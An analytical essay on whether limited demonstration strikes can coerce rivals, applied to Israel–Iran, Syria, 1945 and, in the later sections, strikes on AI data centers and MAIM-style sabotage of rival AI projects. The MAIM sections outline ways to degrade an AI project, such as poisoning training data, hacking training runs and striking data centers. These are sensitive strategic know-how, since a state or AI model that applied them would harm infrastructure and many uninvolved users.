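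## When a demonstration strike can change a rival's decision

Iran's record after April 2024 doesn't settle whether the Isfahan strike changed any decision in Tehran. Whether a small strike can change a government's decision depends on whether it can create the beliefs that would make giving way the better choice. Schelling's point that a threat needs an assurance suggests that one of these is the belief that giving way would prevent the threatened attack.

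### A simple rule for giving way

Schelling made this argument in words. The rule below is only an illustration of it, with invented numbers. A government must decide whether to give up something that a rival objects to, and its decision depends on five quantities:

- *p*, its belief that the rival can carry out a large strike
- *q*, the chance that a rival able to do so will strike if the government defies it
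- *r*, the chance that such a rival will strike even if the government complies
- *L*, the loss from that strike
- *C*, the cost of complying

A government that defies the threat can expect to lose p × q × L. If it complies, it loses C for certain and can still expect to lose another p × r × L. It therefore expects to lose less by complying when p × L × (q − r) is greater than C.

Suppose L is 100 and C is 20.

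| What the government believes | p | q | r | p × L × (q − r) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 15 | Defy |
| The rival can get through | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 27 | Comply |
| The rival can get through but is reluctant to do more | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 13.5 | Defy |
| The rival can get through and is preparing to attack anyway | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9 | Defy |

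In the second row, the strike convinces the government that the rival is capable and changes nothing else, as its planners hoped. But the strike is also evidence about the rival's intentions. Officials may decide that a rival who hits only a radar is afraid to do more, or is clearing a path for its bombers. Either conclusion brings the total below the original 15, so the strike makes compliance less likely even though it proves the rival's capability.

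Proof of capability also has limits. With q at 0.5 and r at 0.2, the government complies once p passes about 0.67, so a demonstration doesn't change its decision if p was already above that level. If the gap between q and r is 0.2 or less, the government will defy the threat even when it is certain that the rival can carry it out.

The rival could also get the same result without a strike. If a believable promise lowered r from 0.2 to 0.05 while p stayed at 0.5, the total would rise to 22.5 and the government would comply. The rival could also ask for less. If complying meant a loss of only 10, the government would comply at the original total of 15.

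In the earlier example about Iran's buried enrichment halls, planners raised their estimate of the chance that Israel could destroy the halls from 30 to 34 percent after the radar strike. With the same q, r and L, that moves the total from 9 to 10.2, still far below the 20 that Iran would lose by abandoning the program. Iran would have lost much less by holding fire in the days after its April salvo. If that loss was 5, Iran would have held fire with or without the strike, because both totals exceed 5.

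### What the rule leaves out

A threat affects how much its target loses by complying, because complying can hurt the target's pride. Schelling observes that obeying a compellent threat looks more like submission than obeying a deterrent one, because the target has to do something visible. If the Americans had left their base at Guantanamo after Fidel Castro turned off its water, everyone would have seen it as surrender, whereas after a drought they could have left because the base was no longer worth the expense. Schelling thought that bombing North Vietnam gave its government a stronger reason to stop supporting the Vietcong, the insurgents in the South, but also made stopping more humiliating. If a demonstration strike raises the loss from complying, C, from 20 to 30, the 27 in the table is no longer enough. An attacker may avoid some of that increase by keeping quiet about the strike.

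The rule also treats a government as one person. A general whose career depends on a weapons program has a higher C than a finance minister who has to pay for it, and the government's decision depends on which of them has more influence. Schelling points out that Japan's surrender in 1945 came as much from shifts of authority within its government as from individuals changing their minds. A foreign strike may help the general prevail over the finance minister.

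The example leaves out retaliation, because the government can only comply or defy. In practice it may hit back, and its rival's fear of this would lower q. The government might also attack first if it expects to be struck whatever it does.

The rule also doesn't account for time. The government can repair its defenses or move its equipment underground. If p drops from 0.9 to 0.6 while the two sides are still talking, the total falls from 27 to 18 and defiance is the better choice again. This matters most for demands that take a long time to meet, such as dismantling a large program, which could take years. Schelling adds that an attacker has to be able to keep up the pressure, or resume it, for as long as compliance takes.

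### The record of explicit threats

The largest relevant body of evidence comes from *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011), in which the political scientist Todd Sechser collected 210 episodes where one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. He included only explicit demands for a material change. This ruled out China's 1950 warning to the United States not to enter North Korea, because American troops had not yet crossed the border. He also excluded threats between states already at war. He kept possible bluffs, since a threat that looks insincere in hindsight may have been convincing at the time.

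Sechser counted a threat as successful only if the target complied with the main substance of the demand. He counted the threat against Iraq as a failure because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, even though an American-led coalition then drove its army out.

| Type of threat | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| All threats | 87 of 210 (41.4%) |
| Challenger made a show of force | 81 of 162 (50.0%) |
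| Challenger made no show of force | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
| Challenger had the larger military budget | 59 of 163 (36.2%) |
| Challenger had the smaller military budget | 28 of 47 (59.6%) |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 6 of 33 (18.2%) |
| All other threats | 81 of 177 (45.8%) |

Other estimates are lower. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025), a book chapter, puts the historical success rate of compellence at 35 percent. Cebul, another political scientist, cites a 2003 study by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin that found no complete success among 15 prominent American attempts. That study covered a few hard cases for one powerful country, so its result is compatible with Sechser's. Sechser compares his results with two studies of deterrent threats, which found success rates of 50 and 59 percent. He treats the difference as only tentative support for the common view that compellence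 is harder than deterrence, because states may issue the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

Sechser found that challengers that made a show of force were four times as likely to succeed, but he was counting mobilizations and conspicuous maneuvers, and he recorded violent force separately. A missile strike on a radar is violent force, however small. Every challenger in his data had also said what it wanted. And a state that mobilizes its army probably cares more about the dispute than one that only sends a note, so its threats might have succeeded more often even without the mobilization. Sechser presents these comparisons as a first look that needs more careful statistical work.

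### Why threats from strong states fail

Surprisingly, states with larger military budgets did worse. Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that strong states fail more often because they demand more. In his model, a coercer makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing whether the target is weak or tough. A tough target minds the losses of war relatively little. Both kinds would accept a modest demand. A larger demand is worth more to the coercer, but a weak target would accept it and a tough one would fight.

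The coercer does best to risk the larger demand if the chance that it faces a tough target is below this fraction:

(weak target's cost of war − tough target's cost) ÷ (coercer's cost + weak target's cost)

If war would cost a weak target 0.3, a tough one 0.1 and the coercer 0.2, all as shares of the value of what is in dispute, the fraction is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40 percent. If the coercer were stronger, so that its cost fell to 0.1 and the targets' costs rose by half, to 0.45 and 0.15, the fraction would be 0.3 ÷ 0.55, or about 55 percent. The stronger coercer will gamble even when the target is slightly more likely to be tough than weak. Under Sechser's assumptions, its threats would fail about 15 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the weaker coercer. It still does better on average because its successes are worth more and war costs it less.

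Sechser then adds the possibility of a second crisis, which gives a weak target a reason to refuse demands it would otherwise accept, because giving in would reveal that the coercer can safely ask for more next time. Suppose the first coercer in the example has an even chance of winning a war, and both sides value the possible second dispute half as much as the first. A weak target would then give up at most 70 percent of the disputed item, compared with 80 percent if it expected no second crisis. A coercer that could credibly promise to make no further demands would get the full 80 percent.

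The Soviet Union's demands on Finland in 1939 show how coercion by a stronger state can fail. Stalin wanted islands, a naval base and a new border to protect Leningrad from a German attack. He softened some of the demands but not enough for the Finns, who refused even though their country was far weaker. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, uses the same crisis to argue that strong states tend to underestimate how much giving in damages a target's reputation. They could compensate with a smaller demand or some kind of payment, but they offer too little because they misjudge that damage.

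Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, puts more weight on r. He says that strong states get their way only about a third of the time, often because the target expects punishment even if it obeys. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, argues that the steps a coercer takes to make its threats more credible and severe also undermine its assurances. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* makes a similar argument about power and suggests that powerful states need a reputation for restraint to make their promises believable. Its evidence comes from a survey experiment in which Americans considered an imaginary dispute with China. The experiment is useful for understanding how people reason, but survey respondents have much less at stake than a cabinet deciding whether to give up a weapons program.

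These explanations can all be true at once, and Sechser's data can't show which matters most. Strong states may also get more of what they want without making an explicit threat, which would leave his sample with the harder cases. *Standoffs*, a book chapter about more than 200 compellent threats, finds only that nuclear weapons give a state no advantage when it makes such threats, while the table suggests that they make its threats less effective.

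### The strike on Shayrat

Sechser's data end in 2001, so they don't include the American attack on Syria's Shayrat air base in April 2017. On 4 April a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in northwestern Syria. Three days later two American destroyers fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, where American officials said the attacking jet had taken off. The United States warned Russia beforehand because Russian personnel were at the base. Defense Secretary James Mattis said the missiles had damaged or destroyed a fifth of Syria's working aircraft, a large share for a demonstration strike, but Syrian jets were flying from the base again within about a day.

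President Trump announced the attack on Syria himself and said he wanted to prevent and deter the use of chemical weapons. Syria therefore knew what the United States wanted and could comply by not using them.

Syria's leaders can hardly have doubted that American missiles could reach their airfields, so the strike had little effect on p but was more informative about q. President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, but after a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013 he accepted a deal to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons instead of bombing the country. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, now had evidence that a different American president would use force.

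This may have worked for a while. In late June 2017 the White House said that Syria seemed to be preparing another chemical attack and threatened severe consequences if it carried one out. Two days later Mattis said Syria appeared to have taken the warning seriously, though outsiders can't tell whether it had been planning an attack.

If the Shayrat strike did deter Syria, the effect did not last. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian air force helicopters had dropped chlorine on Saraqib in February 2018 and on Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April, exactly a year after the strike. The attack on Douma killed 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons.

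The rule may help explain the failure. Assad risked only a modest loss if he expected the next American strike to resemble the last. He may also have had more to lose by holding back, because his forces were trying to drive the last rebels out of Douma, and the rebels agreed to leave within about a day of the chlorine attack. American officials had also given conflicting accounts of whether they wanted Assad removed, which made it harder for him to know how much safer he would be if he complied.

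Shayrat may have had a narrower effect. The Khan Shaykhun attack used sarin, a nerve agent. The two later attacks that investigators attributed to the government used chlorine, which is usually less deadly and easier to deny. Assad may have concluded that Washington would tolerate chlorine. But his forces had used chlorine before 2017, so the pattern could reflect what they had available or thought they needed in each battle.

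### The 1945 dispute over a demonstration

The best-known argument about a demonstration dates from 11 June 1945, before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb. A committee of scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report proposed exploding one in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. If Japan then ignored an ultimatum, the United States might still use the weapon with international support.

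A Scientific Panel advising the government disagreed five days later. Its members were Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. "We can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war," they wrote, and they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They also said scientists had no special competence in the political and military questions involved.

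The two groups were partly answering different questions. Franck's committee worried mainly about what would happen after the war, fearing that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of atomic weapons and start an arms race. The panel was asking how to make Japan surrender. A demonstration could have failed to do that and still helped the committee's aim.

There were also practical objections. By later accounts, officials and scientists who discussed the idea over lunch on 31 May worried that the bomb might not go off, or that the Japanese might move Allied prisoners into the area if they knew where to expect it. The United States would also have very few bombs that summer, so using one on an empty island would leave fewer to carry out the threat.

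Japan's leaders already knew that American bombers could reach their cities, since a single raid in March 1945 had burned much of Tokyo. A demonstration of the atomic bomb would have taught them about its destructive power. The Isfahan strike, by contrast, demonstrated Israel's reach but not destructive power.

A demonstration also would not have changed what Japan stood to lose by surrendering or what would happen afterwards. On 26 July the Allies demanded that Japan's armed forces surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction." They didn't mention the atomic bomb or say whether Japan could keep its emperor, which mattered enormously to its leaders. In the terms of the rule, C was very high for Japan, and it had little idea what it would gain by surrendering.

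The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, the day Soviet forces attacked the Japanese army in Manchuria. Even after Hiroshima, the head of Japan's navy staff doubted that the Americans had many more such bombs. The six men who directed Japan's war effort remained split over surrender terms until the emperor intervened. Japan surrendered only after an American reply implied that he could keep his throne under Allied authority. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet attack each contributed to the surrender.

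Destroying two cities did not by itself make Japan surrender, so the panel was probably right that an explosion in a desert would not have either. It is less certain that a demonstration combined with a promise about the emperor would have failed, because nobody tried it. Schelling describes the Hiroshima bomb as a threat to the whole country, with the survivors in Tokyo as its political target. On that view, the bombing of Hiroshima was itself a demonstration.

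### When the attacker never says what it wants

Sechser left threats without an explicit demand out of his dataset, because a target that does not comply with an implied demand may have misunderstood it. The Isfahan strike would therefore not have qualified even if it had happened before 2001. He also does not count an outcome as a success just because the challenger eventually got what it wanted. For example, he treats the American threat against Iran in 1979 as a failure because the danger of an attack had passed by the time Iran released its American hostages in 1981.

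Whether the Isfahan strike succeeded depends on what Israel was demanding. It succeeded if Israel only wanted the April exchange to end, but not if Israel wanted to prevent further missile attacks or slow Iran's enrichment. An attacker that never states a demand can choose one that fits the outcome and call the strike a success. Sechser suggests that the evidence is clearer when a state gives up something it already has, because the state probably would have kept it otherwise.

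A vague demand does have the advantage that it can be less embarrassing to meet, because journalists can't tell when a government has given in. Schelling made this point in reply to critics who asked, when President Johnson began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, how its government could comply if it didn't know exactly what he wanted. By reducing embarrassment, vagueness lowers C, but it also narrows the gap between q and r, since the target can't be sure which behavior will keep it safe.

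Sometimes the attacker isn't sure what to ask for. The Americans may not have known how much control North Vietnam had over the Vietcong, or which kinds of support mattered most. They could only demand a result, and results are hard to judge. Schelling compares this to telling a country that receives foreign aid to get rid of corruption. The country may try and fail, or succeed by luck without trying.

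A demand can be exact without being public. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Attorney General Robert Kennedy made the most explicit American threat in a private meeting with the Soviet ambassador. Sechser includes it because Moscow clearly believed the president had approved it. The Soviet government knew which missiles it had to remove, and the United States could check whether it had done so. Kennedy also said privately that American missiles would leave Turkey, which made it easier for Moscow to comply. Israel could have sent Iran a private demand while staying silent in public, but neither government has disclosed one.

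## What a strike near an AI data center could show and demand

An AI data center is much easier to hit than a buried enrichment plant, but its owner may be able to carry on without it. A state that repeated the Isfahan strike near a data center would therefore prove little about its reach, and its implied threat to hit the data center itself would be weaker.

### How data centers differ from enrichment plants

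| | Iran's enrichment plants | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Fordow was secret until 2009 | Large buildings with heavy power and communications links |
| Hardening | Buried halls, at Fordow reportedly under at least 80 meters of rock | Mostly ordinary buildings, with a few in old mines and bunkers |
| Defenses at the site | Air-defense batteries | Fences, cameras and guards |
| Time to rebuild | No visible repairs more than a year after the 2025 bombing | A year or more for a large new site |
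| What survives destruction | Scientists, and perhaps enriched uranium in tunnels | Staff, other sites, and any models and data copied elsewhere |

Data centers are fragile as well as visible. Goldman, in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, cites an insurance executive who describes them as giant warehouses full of expensive equipment that owners can do little to harden against bombs. Kahn (2026) explains in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that their security is meant to stop spies and saboteurs on the ground. Technology companies have no air defenses of their own, so they depend on their government's.

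Replacing a large site is slow even for a rich owner. The first phase of a planned AI campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) will cost $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Construction began in 2025, and the first fifth of its capacity was due in 2026. In the United States, demand for AI computing exceeds supply, and the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) cites an estimate that 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May.

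A trained AI model is a set of numbers stored in files, so burning down the data center doesn't destroy the model if the owner keeps a copy elsewhere. A training run in progress loses only the work done since the last copy. Nobody can back up enriched uranium this way. The owner can't copy the chips, though, so the main loss is time and computing power. How much that matters depends on how many other sites the owner has.

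### Looking for an equivalent of the Isfahan radar

The Isfahan radar suited a demonstration because it protected valuable sites without being part of them. A data center protected only by fences and guards has no comparable target. Its power and cooling equipment is a poor substitute, because destroying it could shut down the data center the attacker meant to spare. A strike on empty ground nearby would avoid that problem but would look like a miss.

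A hit near an undefended building provides little evidence of capability. Suppose a government is already 95 percent sure that its rival can reach the site, and that a hit is twice as likely if the rival can than if it can't. The hit raises the government's confidence only to about 97 percent.

The government could learn more about whether its rival is willing to destroy the data center. To use invented numbers, suppose the government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the rival would ever do so. If a willing rival has a 50 percent chance of firing a warning shot first, and an unwilling one only 10 percent, a shot raises the government's estimate to about 56 percent. But firing at a field is much less serious than destroying a building worth billions, so an unwilling rival might be more likely to fire than that. If its chance of firing were 30 percent, the estimate would rise only to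 about 29 percent.

A hit on a data center deep inside a large country, by contrast, would be real evidence of reach, because the missile would have to get through national air defenses. Sites may also acquire their own defenses, as the UAE is planning. An air-defense radar beside a data center would be a fairly close equivalent of the one at Isfahan, so owners who protect their sites this way may also give an attacker a target for demonstrating reach.

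### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A strike near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, also damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026).

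AWS divides each of its regions into zones with separate power and cooling, so that the region can keep running if one zone fails. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Three large Emirati banks, two payment firms and the delivery service Careem reported disruption. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls the strikes the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

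Iran's Fars news agency said that the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to find out how such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out that it is hard to see how blowing up a building would reveal that. American rules also generally keep military cloud data inside the United States or on American bases. The US military uses AWS, but nobody has shown publicly that it used these three sites.

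Iran also may not have meant to hit all of them. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, judges it highly likely that the UAE strikes were deliberate, because the drones were accurate and an Iranian agency then listed American technology firms as legitimate targets. It is less certain that the Bahrain strike was deliberate, although Iran gave a reason for attacking that site. The drone may have narrowly missed the data center, or Iran may have been aiming at something else and damaged the data center by accident.

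Iran's attack in Bahrain is the closest real example of a strike near a data center. It would have made a poor demonstration because outsiders couldn't tell what Iran had aimed at and the data center was damaged. At Isfahan, by contrast, the target was clear and the nuclear sites were unharmed.

Iran's next threat was clearer. At the end of March the Revolutionary Guards said they would target American technology companies, and a day later a strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain, according to *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). Goldman dates the attack to 30 April, but that must be a slip because Pattanaik's article appeared on 2 April. The Guards said they would punish the companies "much more severely" if assassinations of Iranians continued, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more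 attacks*. China Daily (2026) reports that the Guards also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai.

In April Iran also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Emirati campus. The video included a map of the site's location, which was not public, and two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the map was accurate. The map was evidence that Iran could locate the site, and Iran produced it without firing anything, but it did not show that a missile could get through.

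On 21 July the Guards claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data site in Bahrain, and called this a response to an American attack on an unfinished nuclear power plant (Kamiar, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). Officials in Bahrain and the United States did not confirm it at first. Goldman later reported that satellite images showed extensive damage to the site.

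AWS said in September that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere. The attacks therefore permanently harmed customers who had no copy in another region and did much less harm to the rest.

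### What the attacks changed

There is no good evidence that the attacks on data centers changed American policy. Goldman reports that the United States responded by hitting an Iranian data center. In July, it bombed Iran for ten days in a row. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, soon after Iran threatened technology companies, but Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil. That probably mattered far more to Washington than Amazon's servers did.

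Companies and their customers reacted more. AWS told customers to move their work out of the region, insurance became more expensive or unobtainable, and some American firms waited to see how the war would go. The Guards claimed that Amazon was preparing to leave the Gulf but offered no evidence, and AWS has said it remains committed to customers in both countries.

Gulf governments kept building. In May, Soliman (2026) argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran had failed to scare off investment. He noted that the investment firm Brookfield was going ahead with a $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar, and that the UAE's ambassador in Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology.

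That looked a little too confident by September, when Reuters reported that the UAE would probably split its planned campus into a network of sites across the country. The UAE was changing where and how it would build, but the first phase continued, and it had not given up the project or its partnership with the Americans. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* presents this as an Iranian victory, which it was only in a narrow sense.

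In a second example, from the war in Ukraine, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Mint reports that the sites contained three supercomputers with American chips that Russia will find hard to replace, although the long-term effect on Russian AI is uncertain. Russia's earlier strikes evidently did not deter Ukraine from attacking data centers too.

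All this is weak evidence about a peacetime demonstration. Iran was already at war when it hit Amazon's sites, so the attacks did not show whether it would risk starting one. By Soliman's figures, about 400 Iranian missiles and drones had got through Gulf defenses by 6 May, and only a handful struck data centers. Nobody can separate the effect of those few from the effects of the others and the closure of the strait.

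The attacks also did lasting damage, whereas a demonstration strike depends on fear of future damage. The buildings were in the UAE and Bahrain, although Iran mainly wanted to change decisions made in Washington and Jerusalem. A state that attacked a data center on its rival's own soil would pressure the government that could comply, but it would also be attacking that government directly.

Better evidence may come from future attacks. The strategist Phillips OBrien (2026) predicts in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that states will almost certainly attack data centers in conflicts short of war.

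### Demanding that a rival abandon the project

The most ambitious demand would be that the rival give up its AI project. Let *V* be what the finished project is worth to the rival, and *K* what the rival still has to spend to finish it. *K* excludes money already spent, because the rival can't get that back whether it gives up the project or not. As before, *p* is the rival's belief in the attacker's capability, and *q* is the chance that the attacker follows through.

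We assume for now that a strike would destroy the project's entire value, that a rival is safe if it halts, and that it does not retaliate.

- Value of continuing: (1 − p × q) × V − K
- Value of halting: 0
- Halting pays only if p × q is greater than 1 − K/V

If K is a fifth of V, p × q has to exceed 0.8. A rival that is 90 percent sure of the attacker's capability would then have to think the attacker about 89 percent likely to follow through. In the earlier example, the warning shot raised the rival's estimate of that likelihood to at most 56 percent.

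The threat gets weaker as the project advances. A rival that still has to spend half of V halts if p × q is above 0.5, but once only a twentieth remains, p × q has to be above 0.95. An attacker therefore has the best chance early on, when there may be little to see and its own government may doubt that the danger is real. A government that expects the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, to give it lasting dominance would put V so high that K hardly mattered, and would continue unless it was almost certain of being hit.

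Copies and other sites make it even harder to compel a halt. If a strike would destroy only 70 percent of the project's value, V, the rival's expected loss is at most 0.7 × V, even if the strike is certain. The rival would give up 0.8 × V by halting, so threatening this strike could not persuade it to do so.

The rule assumes that the rival spends all of K before the strike. If the strike came when the rival had spent only half, the rival could stop and save the rest. For a project with V at 100 and K at 20, that raises the threshold from 0.8 to about 0.89.

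### Asking for a pause or an inspection

A smaller demand is much easier to meet. Suppose V is 100, and the rival would lose 10 by pausing for six months and finishing the project later. If pausing would keep the rival safe, it should agree whenever p × q is above 0.1. It might lose 30 from an inspection that exposed valuable secrets, which would raise the threshold to 0.3. These numbers are guesses, and the rival could lose far more from a pause if the attacker used the time to get ahead. If the attacker paused its own work too, its demand would be more acceptable, and probably more believable as a request for safety.

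Both demands work only if the attacker can check that the rival has complied. Satellites can show whether builders have stopped work, and a site's electricity use gives a rough idea of how busy its chips are. Neither shows whether the chips are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. RUSI points out that cloud companies don't publish who their clients are or where they run each client's work, and that they can move this work between countries with little interruption. An inspector who found the chips idle at one site would not know whether training had continued at another.

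Nuclear inspectors had an easier job than AI inspectors would. Before June 2025 they could report Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent to a tenth of a kilogram, because they can weigh uranium and nobody can duplicate it. AI inspectors would probably need access to records from the chips and to the staff who run them. The rival might reasonably fear that inspectors would steal its methods or tell the attacker exactly where to aim.

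Poor verification weakens the threat of a strike as well as the agreement to pause. Suppose the attacker has a 90 percent chance of being able to strike, and a 50 percent chance of choosing to if it believes the rival is ignoring the pause. The rival would lose 100 in a strike and 10 by pausing. With perfect inspection, pausing reduces its expected loss from a strike by 45, so it does better to pause. Now suppose the attacker suspects cheating 60 percent of the time when the rival is cheating, and 40 percent of the time when it isn't. The chance that the attacker will want to strike is then 30 percent if the rival cheats and 20 percent if it complies. Pausing reduces the expected loss from a strike by only 9, which is less than the 10 the rival loses by pausing, so it does better to continue its work.

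The demands that are easiest to check may also be the least useful. Satellite images would show whether a rival had halted construction at a known site, but the rival could still train a model on chips it already has.

### How a warned rival would adapt

The UAE's new plans indicate what a warned government might do. Besides spreading the campus over several sites, officials are considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. The redesign includes interceptors for drones and missiles, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup power. Iran chose to build underground after the 2020 explosion at Natanz.

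Burial and air defenses lower p, while dispersal reduces what any one strike can destroy. But spreading chips over long distances slows the training of a large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly. The chips that serve customers are easier to split up. A rival might therefore disperse its everyday computing but keep its most advanced training in one or two places, which it would then bury or defend.

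A large AI site is harder to hide than a small laboratory because of its size and power use, so the rival may find it easier to hide what the site is for. It could move its most important work into an ordinary commercial data center, where an attacker would have trouble finding it and a strike would harm many uninvolved customers. Each of these changes would also make a later pause harder to verify.

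A warning could also make the rival hurry. Soliman suggests that danger may push the Gulf states to build faster, citing Taiwan, which developed its chip industry under decades of Chinese threats. Taiwan had other reasons to build that industry, so the comparison is only suggestive. But under the rule, the rival becomes harder to deter if it finishes more of the project before the attacker can act. If K falls from 20 to 10 percent of V, the threshold for giving up rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A hurried team may also cut back on safety testing, which would be bad for an attacker worried about unsafe AI.

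The attacker might still gain some time, because digging tunnels and redesigning a campus could delay a project even if its owner never agreed to pause. Reuters could not establish how much the UAE's changes would affect its costs or schedule, and the Emirati company leading the project says work is progressing as planned.

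## How a nuclear-armed rival might respond

The UAE responded to Iran's attacks by redesigning its AI campus. China or the United States would have other options, because each has nuclear weapons and could hit the attacker's territory. A small strike near one of their data centers would therefore carry a danger that Israel did not face at Isfahan. Most of the published argument about sabotage between the two countries concerns Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which missiles are a late and probably unnecessary step.

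### The MAIM ladder

The idea of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that had it alone might dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to see either outcome as a threat to their survival and to sabotage the project first, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy.

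The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state starts with espionage to learn what its rival is building. It can then damage the project covertly, for instance by having an insider tamper with training data or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, it can openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes on data centers come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues consider them "likely unnecessary." In dire circumstances, a state might also threaten targets unrelated to AI.

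They also suggest ways to contain the conflict. Both sides should explain the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Each should improve its cyberweapons to reduce the need for missiles, and build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Inspections would help each side distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service.

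### Where a demonstration strike would fit

The escalation ladder in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has no step for a demonstration strike. A missile strike on a radar beside a data center would fall between an open cyberattack and a strike on the data center itself, but unlike either of those, it would not damage the AI project.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recommend a series of escalating actions by which a state shows both its discomfort and its willingness to go further. They write that if the two governments have failed to make themselves understood in other ways, a state can use early escalation to show its rival that it has crossed a line. That could describe a radar strike, but it also describes a cyberattack that shuts off a data center's cooling for an afternoon.

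The cyberattack would be easier to reverse and less likely to kill anyone. Its weakness as a demonstration is that the owner's engineers can close the hole once they find how the hackers got in, while a country can't fix its missile defenses nearly as fast. But neither the United States nor China needs much proof that missiles could reach its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues already assume that nobody can defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and maneuverable. A demonstration strike would mainly be evidence of willingness to attack, and a cyberattack could provide some of that evidence too.

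MAIM also depends on both governments knowing how far the other is ready to go, whereas Israel and Iran each found it useful to admit as little as possible. Governments could do both by agreeing on an escalation ladder in private and then keeping quiet about any attack. The victim would still need to know who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can work without this, because the risk of sabotage discourages a developer whoever the saboteur is. But a warning shot requires the victim to know whose demand it is supposed to meet.

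### How likely MAIM is to work

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
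| China's sabotage then delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to small changes in them. If each claim were 80 percent likely, it would be 51 percent, and if each were 50 percent likely, it would be 12.5 percent. The 25 percent estimate covers every kind of sabotage. Delaney thinks China would be far less likely to fire missiles than to hack a data center, so a missile threat would have a much lower chance of success.

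One objection is that MAIM has no clear threshold. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, but a state could expand its computing capacity and training runs gradually, never giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a usable threshold is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

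That comparison is only partly convincing. An attacker knows when it has shut down a power grid, and so do the people living there. But an AI company may hand its research over to machines gradually, and outsiders may not find out until much later. A government that received a warning shot might not know which change in its research had provoked it.

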